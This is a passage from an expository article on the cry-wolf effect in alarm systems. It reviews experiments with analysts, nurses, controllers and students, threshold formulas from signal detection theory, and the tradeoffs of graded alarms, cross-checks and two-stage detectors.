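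| | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 25 | 26 |
| True and false alarms shown | 25 and 25 | 7 and 43 |
| Median share of true alarms escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Median share of escalations that were correct (precision) | 80% | 33% |
| Median share of all decisions that were correct | 74% | 76% |
| Median time taken | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The groups did not differ significantly in the share of true alarms they caught. Comparing averages instead of medians favours the 50% group, at 78% against 69%, but that difference could also be due to chance. Participants in the 86% group saw only seven true alarms, so each one missed lowered a person's score by 14 percentage points.

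The base rate alone can explain nearly all of the large drop in precision, so the drop does not show that participants judged individual alarms less well. Suppose an analyst escalates 78% of true alarms and 25% of false ones, whatever the mix. With 25 alarms of each kind, 76% of the escalations would be correct. With seven true alarms and 43 false ones, only 34% would be. The drop still matters to the senior analyst, because most of the escalated alarms would be false.

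The extra time is better evidence of a change in behaviour. The 86% group spent an average of 21.4 seconds on each alarm, compared with 15.6 seconds in the other group. Participants may have needed longer because they saw too few real attacks to learn what one looked like. In an earlier experiment by Dutt and colleagues, cited in the paper, people trained on alarms that were 52% true later judged a new set more accurately than those trained on alarms that were 12% true. In the thesis on which the 2023 paper is based, Roden suggests the opposite, that many false alarms may teach analysts what normal activity looks like and make real attacks stand out.

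However, participants could hardly show the usual cry-wolf effect, because they had to decide on every alarm, had no other work, and finished within an hour. An analyst with a long queue and other duties might close alarms without reading them. Detection may also suffer only when true alarms are rarer than they were in this study. The paper notes that when Sawyer and Hancock varied the share of malicious emails, people got worse at spotting them only when 99% of the emails were harmless.

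### When the effect weakens

False alarms seem to matter less when people can see the hazard. A controller can follow two aircraft on the radar display, but a nurse outside the room may know only that a monitor has sounded. In the 2015 hospital study, the message sent to nurses' phones gave only the room number and the word "monitor". The later study by the same group found that nurses came faster when no family member was at the bedside, perhaps because they felt able to wait longer when a parent was watching the child.

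An independent view helps people least with the hazards they find hardest to see, which are also the ones for which they most need an alarm. Wickens and colleagues found that when aircraft paths made a conflict hard to visualise, controllers relied more on the alert system but complied with it less. Good average performance could therefore hide poor responses to the few alerts about conflicts that controllers had not already noticed. Some of the lower compliance may reflect the time it takes to understand a complicated conflict.

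The time and effort needed to respond probably explain much of the difference between controllers and nurses. A controller can look at two aircraft and issue an advisory in seconds without leaving the desk, but a nurse must often leave another patient. If every alarm in the 551 hours of video had required a separate two-minute visit, nurses would have spent about 390 hours on visits, or nearly eight hours for each actionable alarm. No nurse with several patients could do that, however much they trusted the monitor. According to the hospital's summary, nurses with only one patient responded faster. Sheltering from a tornado also takes time and effort, especially for someone who has to leave a mobile home at night.

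Feedback can strengthen or weaken the effect, depending on what people learn from it. Nurses who find a loose sensor learn that the alarm was useless. But Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that nurses who had responded to an alarm that needed intervention were among the fastest to respond later. Where feedback is poor, as it often is for tornado warnings and security alerts, people's beliefs about the false-alarm ratio may depend little on the real ratio. Improving the detector may then not increase compliance much until people find out that it has improved.

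Severity gives people a reason to respond even when an alarm is probably false. In the Philadelphia study, nurses responded fastest to alarms for lethal heart rhythms, and the Swedish departments confirmed severe alarms within seconds even when many others were sounding. By the earlier break-even rule, a one-minute check may be worthwhile even at a PPV of 1% if a true alarm signals a cardiac arrest. But staff can only prioritize severe alarms if they know which alarm is sounding before they decide whether to go. The Swedish monitors use different beeps for different levels of severity, whereas the Philadelphia text messages did not distinguish a cardiac arrest from a mildly raised heart rate.

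## Choosing a threshold when a person must respond

Signal detection theory gives a formula for the best alarm threshold, based on how common the hazard is and how bad each kind of error is. The formula doesn't account for how people respond to the alarm. If they respond less often as false alarms become more common, the best threshold can be far higher than the one the formula gives, and even then people may not respond to most hazards.

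### The standard rule

The formula uses the likelihood ratio of a score, which is how many times more likely a hazard is to produce that score than a harmless event is. In the two-hump picture, it is the height of the hazard hump at that score divided by the height of the harmless hump. If the humps have the same width, the ratio is 1 where they cross and rises towards the right.

In its simplest form, the rule is to sound the alarm when

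likelihood ratio > odds against the hazard × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

Staying silent causes a loss if a hazard is present, and sounding the alarm causes a loss if there is none. Sounding the alarm therefore has the lower expected loss when the odds of a hazard, given the score, exceed the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a miss. By Bayes' rule, those odds are the base-rate odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

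The general version also counts the value of being right. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, give a formula that Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived in 1954:

best likelihood ratio = ((1 − b) ÷ b) × (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss),

where b is the base rate. Each bracketed sum is the difference between deciding rightly and wrongly. A hit that saves lives but shuts a factory for a day, for example, is worth less than one that saves the same lives at no cost. The best likelihood ratio is also the slope of the ROC curve at the best operating point, so a low threshold belongs on the flat part of the curve near the top right.

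Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, complained that many fields did not appreciate even the idea of adjusting a threshold to the situation. In one of his examples, manufacturers had chosen the thresholds of early HIV tests for screening donated blood, and Swets and colleagues report that these stayed the same when clinics began using the tests to diagnose people. Wrongly discarding a pint of blood differs greatly from wrongly telling someone that they may have HIV. Infection rates also ranged from about 30 per 100,000 low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 visitors to methadone clinics. If the consequences of each decision were the same for both groups, the best threshold, expressed as a likelihood ratio, would be about 3,000 for the donors and about 1 for the clinic visitors.

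### The fail-safe argument

Designers of safety alarms often rely on a simpler argument for a low threshold:

1. A miss costs far more than a false alarm.
2. If a miss costs far more, the threshold should be low.
3. People will act on every alarm.

Missing a real problem is usually worse than raising a false alarm. A missed crack in an aircraft wing can kill everyone on board, while a false alarm takes the plane out of service for an inspection.

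Even if a miss is far worse than a false alarm, that may not justify a low threshold, because the right threshold also depends on the odds against the hazard. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm but only one event in 1,000 is a hazard, the rule requires a likelihood ratio of about 10, which is a fairly high threshold. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) make the same point about scientific judgements, arguing that deciding how much evidence to require takes base rates as well as values.

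The argument requires only that people don't respond to a smaller share of alarms when the threshold is lowered, not that they act on every alarm. If operators answered half of all alarms whatever the threshold, the alarm would prevent half as much harm and cause half as many wasted responses, so the best threshold would stay the same. The cry-wolf effect violates this requirement because lowering the threshold makes people respond to a smaller share of alarms.

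A threshold that satisfies the rule can still fail because of how people respond to the alarms. Swets and colleagues cite an estimate that a luggage scanner for plastic explosives considered by the FAA, with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, would have raised about five million false alarms for every bomb it found. If each search cost $10, finding a bomb would cost $50 million, which might well be reasonable for saving an airliner. But the plan would only work if screeners searched as carefully after millions of false alarms as they did at the start.

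Aircraft buyers seem to have accepted the fail-safe argument anyway. Swets and colleagues wrote that purchasers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high detection rate without mentioning false alarms, and that manufacturers were willing to comply. Meanwhile, officials were asking whether pilots would keep responding quickly if only one alarm in 20 was true. The FAA had ordered collision-warning devices on airliners shut down because they badly distracted pilots and controllers.

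### A worked example

Consider a detector with a d′ of 3, a hazard that occurs once in 1,000 events, and a miss that costs 10,000 times as much as a false alarm, say $10,000 against $1. The rule gives a likelihood ratio of 999 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.1. Under the equal-variance model, with harmless events averaging a score of 0, the threshold is

d′ ÷ 2 + ln(likelihood ratio) ÷ d′ = 1.5 − 0.77 = 0.73.

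At this threshold the detector catches 99% of hazards and sounds for 23% of harmless events. A million events would produce 988 hits, 12 misses and about 232,000 false alarms, so the PPV (the share of alarms that are true) is about 0.4%. If operators answer every alarm, errors cost about $350,000, compared with $10 million without an alarm or precautions, which strongly supports the fail-safe argument.

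Now suppose that operators can't tell true alarms from false ones, and that they match probabilities, as most students did in the 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton. They answer a share of alarms equal to the PPV, so the share of hazards they act on is the detection rate multiplied by the PPV.

| Threshold | Detection rate | PPV | Hazards acted on if operators match | Loss if they answer every alarm | Loss if they match |
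|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 98.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% | $0.35 million | $9.96 million |
| 2.0 | 84.1% | 3.6% | 3.0% | $1.61 million | $9.70 million |
| 3.0 | 50.0% | 27.0% | 13.5% | $5.00 million | $8.65 million |
| 3.5 | 30.9% | 57.0% | 17.6% | $6.91 million | $8.24 million |
| 4.0 | 15.9% | 83.4% | 13.2% | $8.41 million | $8.68 million |

For operators who match, the best threshold is about 3.5. They act on about 42 times as many hazards at that threshold as they would at 0.73, even though the detector misses more than two thirds of all hazards. Above 3.5, the detector's additional misses outweigh the increase in the operators' response rate. A designer who assumed that operators answered every alarm would choose 3.5 only if a miss were about two and a half times as bad as a false alarm.

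Even the best threshold, 3.5, saves less than $2 million of the $10 million at stake, while operators who answered every alarm at the low threshold would save more than $9.6 million. Raising the threshold therefore recovers very little of the loss caused by matching.

### Operators with their own costs

An operator who shared the designer's costs would answer every alarm rather than match their response rate to the PPV. At a threshold of 0.73, ignoring an alarm loses about $42 on average, while answering it costs at most $1. Answering breaks even at a PPV of about 0.01%, far below the actual 0.4%. Even an event that scores exactly at the threshold has about a 0.01% chance of being a hazard, because the rule sets the threshold where the expected losses from ignoring and answering are equal.

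Without a detector, this operator would treat every event as a hazard, because the base rate of 0.1% is already ten times the break-even figure. The detector is useful mainly because it lets the operator safely ignore the 77% of events for which it stays silent. Only about one in 66,000 of those events is a hazard.

Operators whose own costs differ from the designer's may instead answer every alarm if the PPV is above their break-even point and none if it is below. The designer should then raise the threshold just enough to bring the PPV above that point. If operators need a PPV of 1%, a threshold of about 1.3 is enough, and they will act on 95% of hazards. If they need 10%, like the pieceworker in the earlier example, the threshold has to be about 2.5, and they will act on 69%. Both are far better than the 17.6% that matching allows. Some margin for error would be wise, because operators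 who judged the PPV to be even slightly too low would ignore every alarm.

### Partial matching

Many people neither respond to every alarm nor match their response rate exactly to the share of alarms that prove true. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, model this behaviour for weather warnings. They start with the fable and estimate that six villagers lose $60 between them by running to the hillside for an hour, while a wolf would eat $600 worth of sheep. The boy should therefore raise the alarm whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to 90% of his alarms might be false. On this view, his mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were.

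In their model, the response rate is the probability threshold at which forecasters issue a warning, raised to a power λ. When λ is 0, everyone always responds, and larger values mean less tolerance of false alarms. A similar curve, with the PPV in place of that threshold, gives these results for the worked example.

| λ | Response rate at a PPV of 0.4% | Best threshold | Hazards acted on at the best threshold |
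|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (answer everything) | 100% | 0.73 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 34% | 2.3 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 6.5% | 3.1 | 26% |
| 1 (exact matching) | 0.4% | 3.5 | 18% |

Even a mild cry-wolf effect moves the best threshold a long way. Bustamante and Bliss's students, who answered 40% to 51% of alarms at a PPV of 18%, would have a λ of roughly 0.4 to 0.5, which puts the best threshold at about 3. This is an extrapolation, because the laboratory experiments on matching described earlier did not include PPVs below 10%, and the same curve may not hold at 0.4%.

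The best threshold also depends on whether all operators respond less or only some do. If 10% of operators answer every alarm and the rest match, the best threshold is 3.4. Once more than about 22% answer every alarm, it drops abruptly to around 1.0, because the hazards these operators catch at a low threshold outnumber those the others would catch at a high one. The average response rate therefore isn't enough to choose a threshold.

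Roulston and Smith found that allowing for imperfect compliance when setting the threshold could more than halve expected losses if protection cost 1% of the loss it prevented, confident forecasts were common and users were only slightly intolerant of false alarms. The best threshold for warning was then a probability of about 30%, compared with 1% under the standard rule. When confident forecasts were rare and users were very intolerant, changing the threshold reduced losses by less than 5%, because users responded only to near-certain warnings, which forecasters could seldom give.

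People's tolerance for false alarms may also depend on how the system has performed recently. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022), in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, simulated a flood-warning system in which public trust rises and falls with the system's recent successes and failures. More false alarms led to less preparation and more damage, so the best threshold had to balance false alarms against missed floods. If trust behaves this way in practice, the best threshold may be different after a run of false alarms than after a correct warning.

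### Treating detector and operator as one system

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed settings such as flight decks and power-plant control rooms, where an automatic monitor alerts a human, who may then examine the data, confirm or reject the alarm and take action. They modelled the monitor and the human as a single detector with two noisy channels. The channels are partly correlated because unusual data can mislead both.

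Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the automatic monitor the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold does not give the best performance for the whole system, which depends heavily on how the operator decides when to look and how carefully. They concluded that designers could make large gains by adjusting the monitor to the operator's workload. Wickens and Colcombe summarise the analysis as showing that the operator and monitor together may outperform the operator alone only when the false-alarm rate is fairly low.

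Workload can justify a high threshold even if operators trust the alarm completely. In the worked example, suppose operators have time to check 2,000 alarms per million events and always recognise a hazard when they check. At a threshold of 0.73, they could check fewer than one alarm in 100, and if they chose at random they would find about eight of the 1,000 hazards. Raising the threshold to 2.97 would reduce alarms to 2,000, so they could check them all and would find 512 hazards.

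In one experiment, sixty students ran a simulated chemical plant in which 30% of containers were faulty. Some had an alarm with a d′ of 1.7 set to a low threshold, and others had the same alarm set to a high one. The PPV was 43% at the low threshold and 69% at the high one. Under the equal-variance model, the alarm itself would miss about 3% of faults at the low threshold and about a quarter at the high one. Yet students with the high-threshold alarm missed significantly fewer faults overall, because they answered every alarm, while most of those with the low-threshold alarm answered only some.

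This is good evidence that a person and a detector together can miss fewer hazards even when the detector alone misses more. However, students lost the same two points for missing a fault as for repairing a good container, and they could not check whether an alarm was true. At a PPV of 43%, they would therefore score better on average by ignoring the alarm. The experiment can't show that operators would behave the same way if they knew that a miss did thousands of times more harm than a false alarm.

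### Blood-pressure alarms and lead time

A theoretical model published in 2015 applied probability matching to hospital alarms for low systolic blood pressure, the pressure when the heart beats. If the alarm sounds at 90 mm Hg, the model predicts that clinicians will respond 8.6% of the time. If clinicians match probabilities, the best setting is 77 mm Hg. Although the number is lower, this is a higher threshold in the sense used here, because a patient's pressure has to fall further before the alarm sounds.

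The model also covers clinicians who can answer only a limited number of alarms. It predicts that they would be significantly more likely to rescue patients with a tiered alarm that shows how far the pressure has fallen, presumably because they could go first to the patients in most danger.

These are predictions, not observations of clinicians. The hospital studies described earlier suggest that nurses often distinguish urgent alarms from trivial ones. If so, nurses whose response rate equals the PPV could still respond to most of the patients who need help. A hospital that moved its alarm threshold to 77 mm Hg based on the model could delay treatment for patients whom its nurses would have reached in time.

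Small changes to a setting can remove many hospital alarms. Dartmouth-Hitchcock's *Alarm Management* analysed more than 150,000 hours of monitoring on general wards. Setting the oxygen alarm at 80% instead of 88% reduced alarms by 88%, and a 15-second delay before sounding removed a further 71%. But counting alarms does not measure how many patients would have received help too late.

Blood pressure often falls gradually, so a stricter threshold may delay the alarm instead of preventing it. Whether the delay matters depends on how long the response takes. *Warning Systems in Risk Management* (Paté-Cornell, 1986) included this in an early model of the cry-wolf effect, which combined the quality of the signal, people's memory of earlier alerts and the benefit of having more time to act. A later paper by Paté-Cornell, *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, uses the example of a fire alarm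 and recommends a threshold at which people will respond and still have enough time to do so.

There may be no threshold that gives people enough time to act and keeps false alarms rare enough for them to trust the warning. A flood alarm that sounds early enough for a town to evacuate may be false too often for residents to obey it, and raising the threshold enough for them to believe it may delay the alarm until the roads have flooded. Wickens and Colcombe describe a similar conflict in cockpit traffic displays, where predicting further ahead gives pilots more time but makes the aircraft's future paths less certain.

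### Other ways to get a response

Raising the threshold causes more misses but makes operators more likely to respond to an alarm. A designer should first ask whether operators could be persuaded, paid or equipped to answer more alarms at the low threshold. In the worked example, getting every operator to answer alarms at that threshold would cut losses from $9.96 million to $0.35 million, so the organisation could afford to spend a great deal on it.

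Training is the cheapest of these remedies, and it has a good chance of working if operators don't know how much harm an ignored hazard can cause. In hospitals, however, one review found no studies in which training or efforts to increase staff commitment had lastingly improved alarm response. Training also doesn't help operators who have no time to respond.

More staff can make a lower threshold worthwhile. If operators could check 20,000 alarms per million events instead of 2,000, the best threshold would fall from 2.97 to about 2.07, and they would find 824 hazards instead of 512. The extra checks would cost about $18,000 at $1 each and prevent about $3.1 million in losses. But the PPV would also fall from 26% to 4%, so the benefit would disappear if the new staff began matching their response rate to the PPV.

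Automatic action removes the problem of getting a person to respond. If a machine could take the precaution for $1, a threshold of 0.73 would limit losses to $0.35 million. But an automatic shutdown may cost far more than having someone look at a gauge. If each unnecessary shutdown cost $1,000, the best threshold would be about 3.0 and losses would be about $6.3 million, still less than the $8.24 million with operators who match. At $10,000 per unnecessary shutdown, automatic action would do slightly worse than those operators. These figures leave out the cost of justified shutdowns, which would make automation somewhat less attractive.

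Sometimes the best remedy is to make the hazard less likely or less harmful. Paté-Cornell designed the 1986 method partly to compare warning systems with other ways of managing risk. A factory might do better to replace a corroding pipe than to look for the ideal leak-alarm threshold.

### Pricing a rare disaster

The standard rule requires an estimate of how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, which is hard to make when the miss could be a disaster that has never happened. In the worked example, changing this ratio by a factor of ten moves the threshold by about 0.77. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1.5 and the detector sounds for 7% of harmless events. At a ratio of 100,000, the threshold is just below 0 and the detector sounds for 51% of them. A tenfold error in a very low base rate has the same effect, and designers of alarms for rare disasters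 may easily get both the ratio and the base rate wrong by that much.

The harm from false alarms is also hard to estimate, because much of it may fall on other people. Swets and colleagues note that one aircraft circling a busy airport because of a wind-shear alarm can add to the strain on air traffic control for several hours. A designer who counted only the extra fuel would underestimate the harm and set the threshold too low.

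Officials are often reluctant to say how many false alarms they would accept to avoid a miss. According to Swets and colleagues, no court has said how many harmless people doctors should keep in hospital to avoid discharging one who turns out to be violent. Experts who name a threshold may disagree widely. In a survey of medical directors of AIDS counselling and testing centres, 43% would advise a patient against pregnancy if the probability of infection was above 15%, while another 30% would do so only at 95%.

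Every threshold implies a judgment about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, even if the designer never states it. A designer who tries to make as many correct decisions as possible treats the two errors as equally bad. In the worked example, that gives a threshold of 3.8, at which the detector misses 79% of hazards. A designer who says that preventing a disaster justifies any number of false alarms should, by the same rule, build an alarm that never stops. Swets and colleagues argue for stating these judgments openly, because critics can then challenge them and help to improve the decision.

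If operators match probabilities, the best threshold stays at about 3.5 whether a miss is 1,000 or 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm, because operators answer so few false alarms that almost all the loss comes from hazards they don't act on. The best threshold depends far more on how quickly their response rate falls as false alarms increase, which a designer can measure without waiting for a disaster.

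## Graded alarms, cross-checks and two-stage detectors

With a single threshold, a designer has to trade hazards that the detector misses against hazards that people ignore. Three designs ease this tradeoff. A graded alarm shows operators how probable the hazard is, a cross-check lets them look at the data behind the alarm, and in a two-stage system a second detector tests the first one's alarms before anyone hears them.

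### Graded alarms

A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, has two or more thresholds. A score above the lower one might turn on a yellow light, and a score above the upper one a red light. The detector's d′ stays the same, but the operator learns more about the score than a yes-or-no alarm would show.

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested the idea in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*. Colcombe (2006) describes the experiment in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into a Multi-Task Situations*. Participants did an easy or hard tracking task while making diagnostic decisions with the help of an alarm. The alarm used either colours or speech, and had either two states or four: silence, "possible signal", "likely signal" and "urgent signal". The four-state alarm improved the diagnostic decisions when tracking was hard, but did not affect tracking performance. The experiment had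 only four participants, so it was little more than a pilot study.

One would expect a benefit because busy operators have to decide whether an alarm is worth an interruption. Colcombe cites Woods (1995), who argued that operators should be able to judge this before turning away from their work.

Bustamante and Bliss provide better evidence. The 30 students in their study, discussed earlier, each spent one session with a single-level alarm and another with a graded one. Each session had 100 alarms, 18 of them true.

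| | Single alarm | Graded, low level | Graded, high level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 100 | 84 | 16 |
| True alarms | 18 | 4 | 14 |
| PPV | 18% | 5% | 88% |

With the graded alarm, students answered 80% of true alarms instead of 56%, and 27% of false ones instead of 54%. The increase for true alarms was larger when students were busy. If students could not tell true from false alarms within a level, these figures imply that they answered about 96% of high-level alarms and 25% of low-level ones, and so ignored about three of the four real problems in the low level.

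### What happens to the lower level

Experiments at the Technical University of Berlin show the same pattern in the simulated chemical plant described earlier. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, summarises one that compared a single-level alarm with a PPV of 43% with a graded one. Participants responded to about 70% of the single-level alarms. With the graded version, they responded to 99% of red alarms (PPV 88%) and 31% of yellow warnings (PPV 29%).

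At those rates, the graded alarm would have greatly reduced wasted work without improving safety. In a block of 100 containers, participants with the graded alarm would have repaired about 13 good containers, compared with about 27 for the single alarm. But they would also have repaired slightly fewer faulty ones, about 19 compared with 20.

Wiczorek and colleagues then gave 44 students either a single-level alarm or a graded alarm with two or three alert levels. All three had a d′ of 1.7 and the same lowest threshold, so each gave 68 alerts per 100 containers.

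| Version | Alert | PPV | Alerts given | Alerts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single alarm | Red | 43% | 68 | 38 |
| Two levels | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 52 | 12 |
| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 18 | 12 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 34 | 1 |

Each added level reduced the number of wrong decisions by reducing unnecessary repairs. The number of missed faults did not differ significantly. With three levels, students responded to only one of the 34 yellow warnings, although about six of the 34 were true.

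Students had good reason to ignore the yellow warnings, because the scoring again rewarded a response only when the PPV was above 50%. In Bustamante and Bliss's study, the low-level alarms had a PPV of 5%, which was also well below the break-even value of about 14%. These experiments therefore show that people may ignore the lowest alarm level when responding to it isn't worthwhile, but they don't show how people would respond to a warning that meant a 5% chance of disaster.

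If so, a designer could drop that level and raise the threshold. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2020), in *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, tested this. Besides the low-threshold and high-threshold groups described in the previous section, their experiment had two groups with graded alarms like those in the table. Ten of the 14 students with three alert levels ignored at least 90% of the yellow warnings. Both graded groups missed significantly more faults than the group with the high-threshold alarm.

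The high-threshold alarm combined the red and amber alerts into one, and students always answered it. When amber was a separate level with a PPV of 50%, only about half the students answered nearly all of its warnings. Separating doubtful alerts from likely ones gives people a reason to ignore the doubtful ones, including those that are true.

Wickens and Colcombe found no clear benefit from a second alert level on their cockpit traffic display. The extra level marked aircraft that would pass just inside or just outside the limit for a conflict. It did not improve pilots' overall accuracy in judging conflicts, and in the first experiment their tracking was slightly worse with it. About half of these alerts were true, so pilots still had to examine the display each time, which may be why the extra level saved them no effort. Colcombe ran two further experiments with memory and arithmetic tasks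 in place of tracking, and concluded from all four that graded alerts did not make up for the drawbacks of a lower threshold.

A graded alarm can still protect a designer who doesn't know how operators will respond. In the previous section's worked example, operators who matched their response rate to the PPV acted on 0.4% of hazards at a threshold of 0.73 and 17.6% at the best single threshold, 3.5. With a graded alarm using both thresholds, they would act on about 17.8%. The lower level adds almost nothing for them because its PPV is only 0.3%. But operators who answered every alarm would act on 99% of hazards with the graded alarm and only 31% with the single threshold of 3.5.

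The levels also need recalibrating when the base rate changes. Bustamante and Bliss's high-level alarm had a PPV of 88% when problems occurred in one second out of 100. If problems became ten times rarer, the same threshold would give a PPV of about 41%, so an "88% likely" label would be badly wrong.

### Cross-checks

In a cross-check, the operator looks at the raw data before deciding whether to act. Manzey and colleagues studied the effect in four experiments with 256 students. In the first, described earlier, students could not check alarms, and most of those whose alarms had a PPV of 50% or less left many unanswered. The other three experiments used the same five PPVs, from 10% to 90%.

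| Experiment | Students | Time for a check | Other work | Most common response at a PPV of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No check possible | Arithmetic | Ignore |
| 2 | 80 | About 8 seconds | Arithmetic | Check |
| 3 | 60 | About 14 seconds | Arithmetic | Check |
| 4 | 60 | About 8 seconds | Arithmetic and coolant valves | Ignore |

In the second experiment, students could check a container by clicking a button, choosing the container from a menu and waiting two seconds for a heat image that always showed whether it was faulty. They could not do arithmetic during a check. In the two groups with the least reliable alarms, only two students ignored more than half of the alarms, and none ignored 90%. Checking was the most common response at every PPV up to 70%. Only the group with a PPV of 90% usually repaired the container without checking.

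Students responded correctly to 98% of alarms when the PPV was 10%, but to only 82% when it was 70%, because students with the higher-PPV alarm more often acted without checking.

The checks left students less time for the arithmetic task of ordering chemicals for the plant. Students whose alarms had PPVs of 50% or less completed an average of 60.5 orders per block, about a fifth fewer than the 74.7 in the first experiment.

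By the scoring rule, some of this checking was wasteful. At a PPV of 10%, checking an alarm earned 2 points and ignoring it earned an average of 1.6, so a check gained only 0.4 points. At the pace of the first experiment, eight seconds of arithmetic would have earned about 1.1 points instead. At a PPV of 50%, a check gained 2 points, more than the arithmetic would have earned.

Students whose alarm had a PPV of 90% accepted a one-in-ten risk of an unnecessary repair, while those whose alarm had a PPV of 10% mostly refused a one-in-ten risk of a miss, although either error lost them two points. Manzey and colleagues suggest that students may have seen a miss as more serious in a chemical plant, or may have been more comfortable following the alarm and being wrong than ignoring it and being wrong. In a real plant, where a miss is usually worse, the extra checks could be worthwhile.

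The third experiment made students check both temperature and pressure, which nearly doubled the checking time. They checked slightly fewer alarms, but the pattern across PPVs stayed much the same, and only three of the 60 students ignored more than 80% of their alarms. The extra effort more clearly affected how often they checked containers that had received a green light.

Giving students more work had a larger effect. In the fourth experiment, they also had to open and close valves in the right order to replace the plant's coolant. Students in the group with a PPV of 10% now ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. At 30% and 50%, checking remained the most common response. At 70%, students answered most alarms without checking. Spare time therefore seems to matter more than the length of a single check, at least when the check takes seconds.

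The workload also changed how often students checked green lights. In the second experiment, they checked almost none when 98% of green lights were correct, but about 40% when 93% were correct. In the fourth, they checked only about 9% when 93% were correct. A busy operator may thus lose both benefits of a cross-check, investigating fewer doubtful alarms and catching fewer of the detector's misses.

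The four experiments did not randomly assign which students had a check button. But the experiment that compared the 43% alarm with a graded one did assign its 60 participants at random, and gave half of them a way to check. With the single alarm, participants who could check did so for 92% of alerts and made far fewer wrong decisions than those who could not.

Combining the two designs saved some of the time spent checking. Participants with the graded alarm checked 92% of yellow warnings but only 37% of red alarms, and they completed more arithmetic than those with the single alarm. This benefit may disappear when checks are more demanding, as Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey found no advantage for graded alarms under that condition in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*.

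All these results come from simulations in which the check was quick. In the four experiments by Manzey and colleagues, it was also never wrong. A nurse who checks a heart trace, by contrast, may still be unsure whether the patient is in danger. Manzey and colleagues say it is still unknown how much uncertainty a check must remove to have the same effect.

### Two-stage detectors

In a two-stage system, a second detector checks each alarm from the first, and the operator hears only the alarms that both raise. The second detector can be slower or more expensive because it examines only a small share of events. Some AI safeguards use this arrangement. Wickens and Colcombe trace the study of combined detectors back to Pollack and Madans (1964).

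As before, an alarm multiplies the odds of a hazard by D ÷ F, the detector's detection rate over its false-alarm rate. Suppose the two detectors' errors are independent given the truth. Among harmless events, a false alarm from the first then makes one from the second no more likely, and among hazards the same is true of misses. In that case the likelihood ratios multiply:

odds after both alarms = odds before × (D₁ ÷ F₁) × (D₂ ÷ F₂).

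The combined detection rate is D₁ × D₂ and the combined false-alarm rate is F₁ × F₂. If each detector has a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the pair has a detection rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. Two alarms together multiply the odds by 99 × 99 = 9,801.

In the earlier example, with 100 hazards in a million events, one such detector gave 99 hits and 9,999 false alarms. Adding the second leaves 98 hits and about 100 false alarms, which raises the PPV from 1% to almost 50%. Reaching that PPV by raising the first detector's threshold would miss about 19 hazards instead of two.

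The effect on operators could be even larger. If they matched their response rate to the PPV, they would act on about one hazard in 100 with the first detector alone and about 49 in 100 with both.

### When both detectors make the same mistakes

It is a strong assumption that the two detectors' false alarms are independent. The harmless events that set off the first detector are the ones that look most like hazards, so they may also set off the second. For example, a second smoke alarm beside the first would probably respond to the same cooking smoke.

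To see the effect, suppose that the second detector simply repeats the first one's verdict for a share r of harmless events, and judges the rest independently. If both detectors have a false-alarm rate of F, their combined false-alarm rate is

r × F + (1 − r) × F².

Here r is also the correlation between the two detectors' false alarms. The table is based on the earlier rates and the assumption that misses remain independent, so the pair catches 98 of the 100 hazards at every value of r.

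| Correlation between false alarms (r) | Combined false-alarm rate | False alarms per million events | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 100 | 49.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 199 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1,090 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 5,049 | 2% |
| 1 | 1% | 9,999 | 1% |

If the two detectors' false alarms have a correlation of only 0.1, the second detector cuts false alarms about ninefold instead of a hundredfold. Operators who match their response rate to the share of alarms that are true would then act on about 8% of hazards instead of 49%.

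To reveal the problem, the tester has to run the second detector on the first detector's false alarms. At a correlation of 0.1, it would wrongly confirm about 11% of them. A random sample of harmless events would not reveal the problem, because the second detector's false-alarm rate on that sample would be 1% in every row.

Designers can reduce shared errors by having the second detector measure something different from the first. When frying bacon sets off a smoke sensor, a heat sensor may not go off, but a second smoke sensor could, even if it is more accurate on average. A detector that uses independent evidence can therefore be more useful than a slightly better one that uses the same data.

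### The misses that a second stage adds

When an alarm requires two detectors to respond, it fails to sound if either one misses the hazard. Two independent detectors that each catch 90% of hazards catch only 81% together, and three catch 73%. If the detectors tend to miss the same hazards, the second adds fewer misses, because the hazards that the first one catches are mostly easy to detect.

Lowering the first threshold recovers some of these losses. Suppose the first detector has a d′ of 3, the second has the same 99% and 1% rates as before, and their errors are independent. With the first threshold at 2.0, the pair catches 83% of hazards and the second detector examines about 23,000 events per million. Lowering the first threshold to 1.0 raises the detection rate to 97%, but the second detector then examines about 159,000 events per million, and final false alarms rise from about 230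 to about 1,590 per million.

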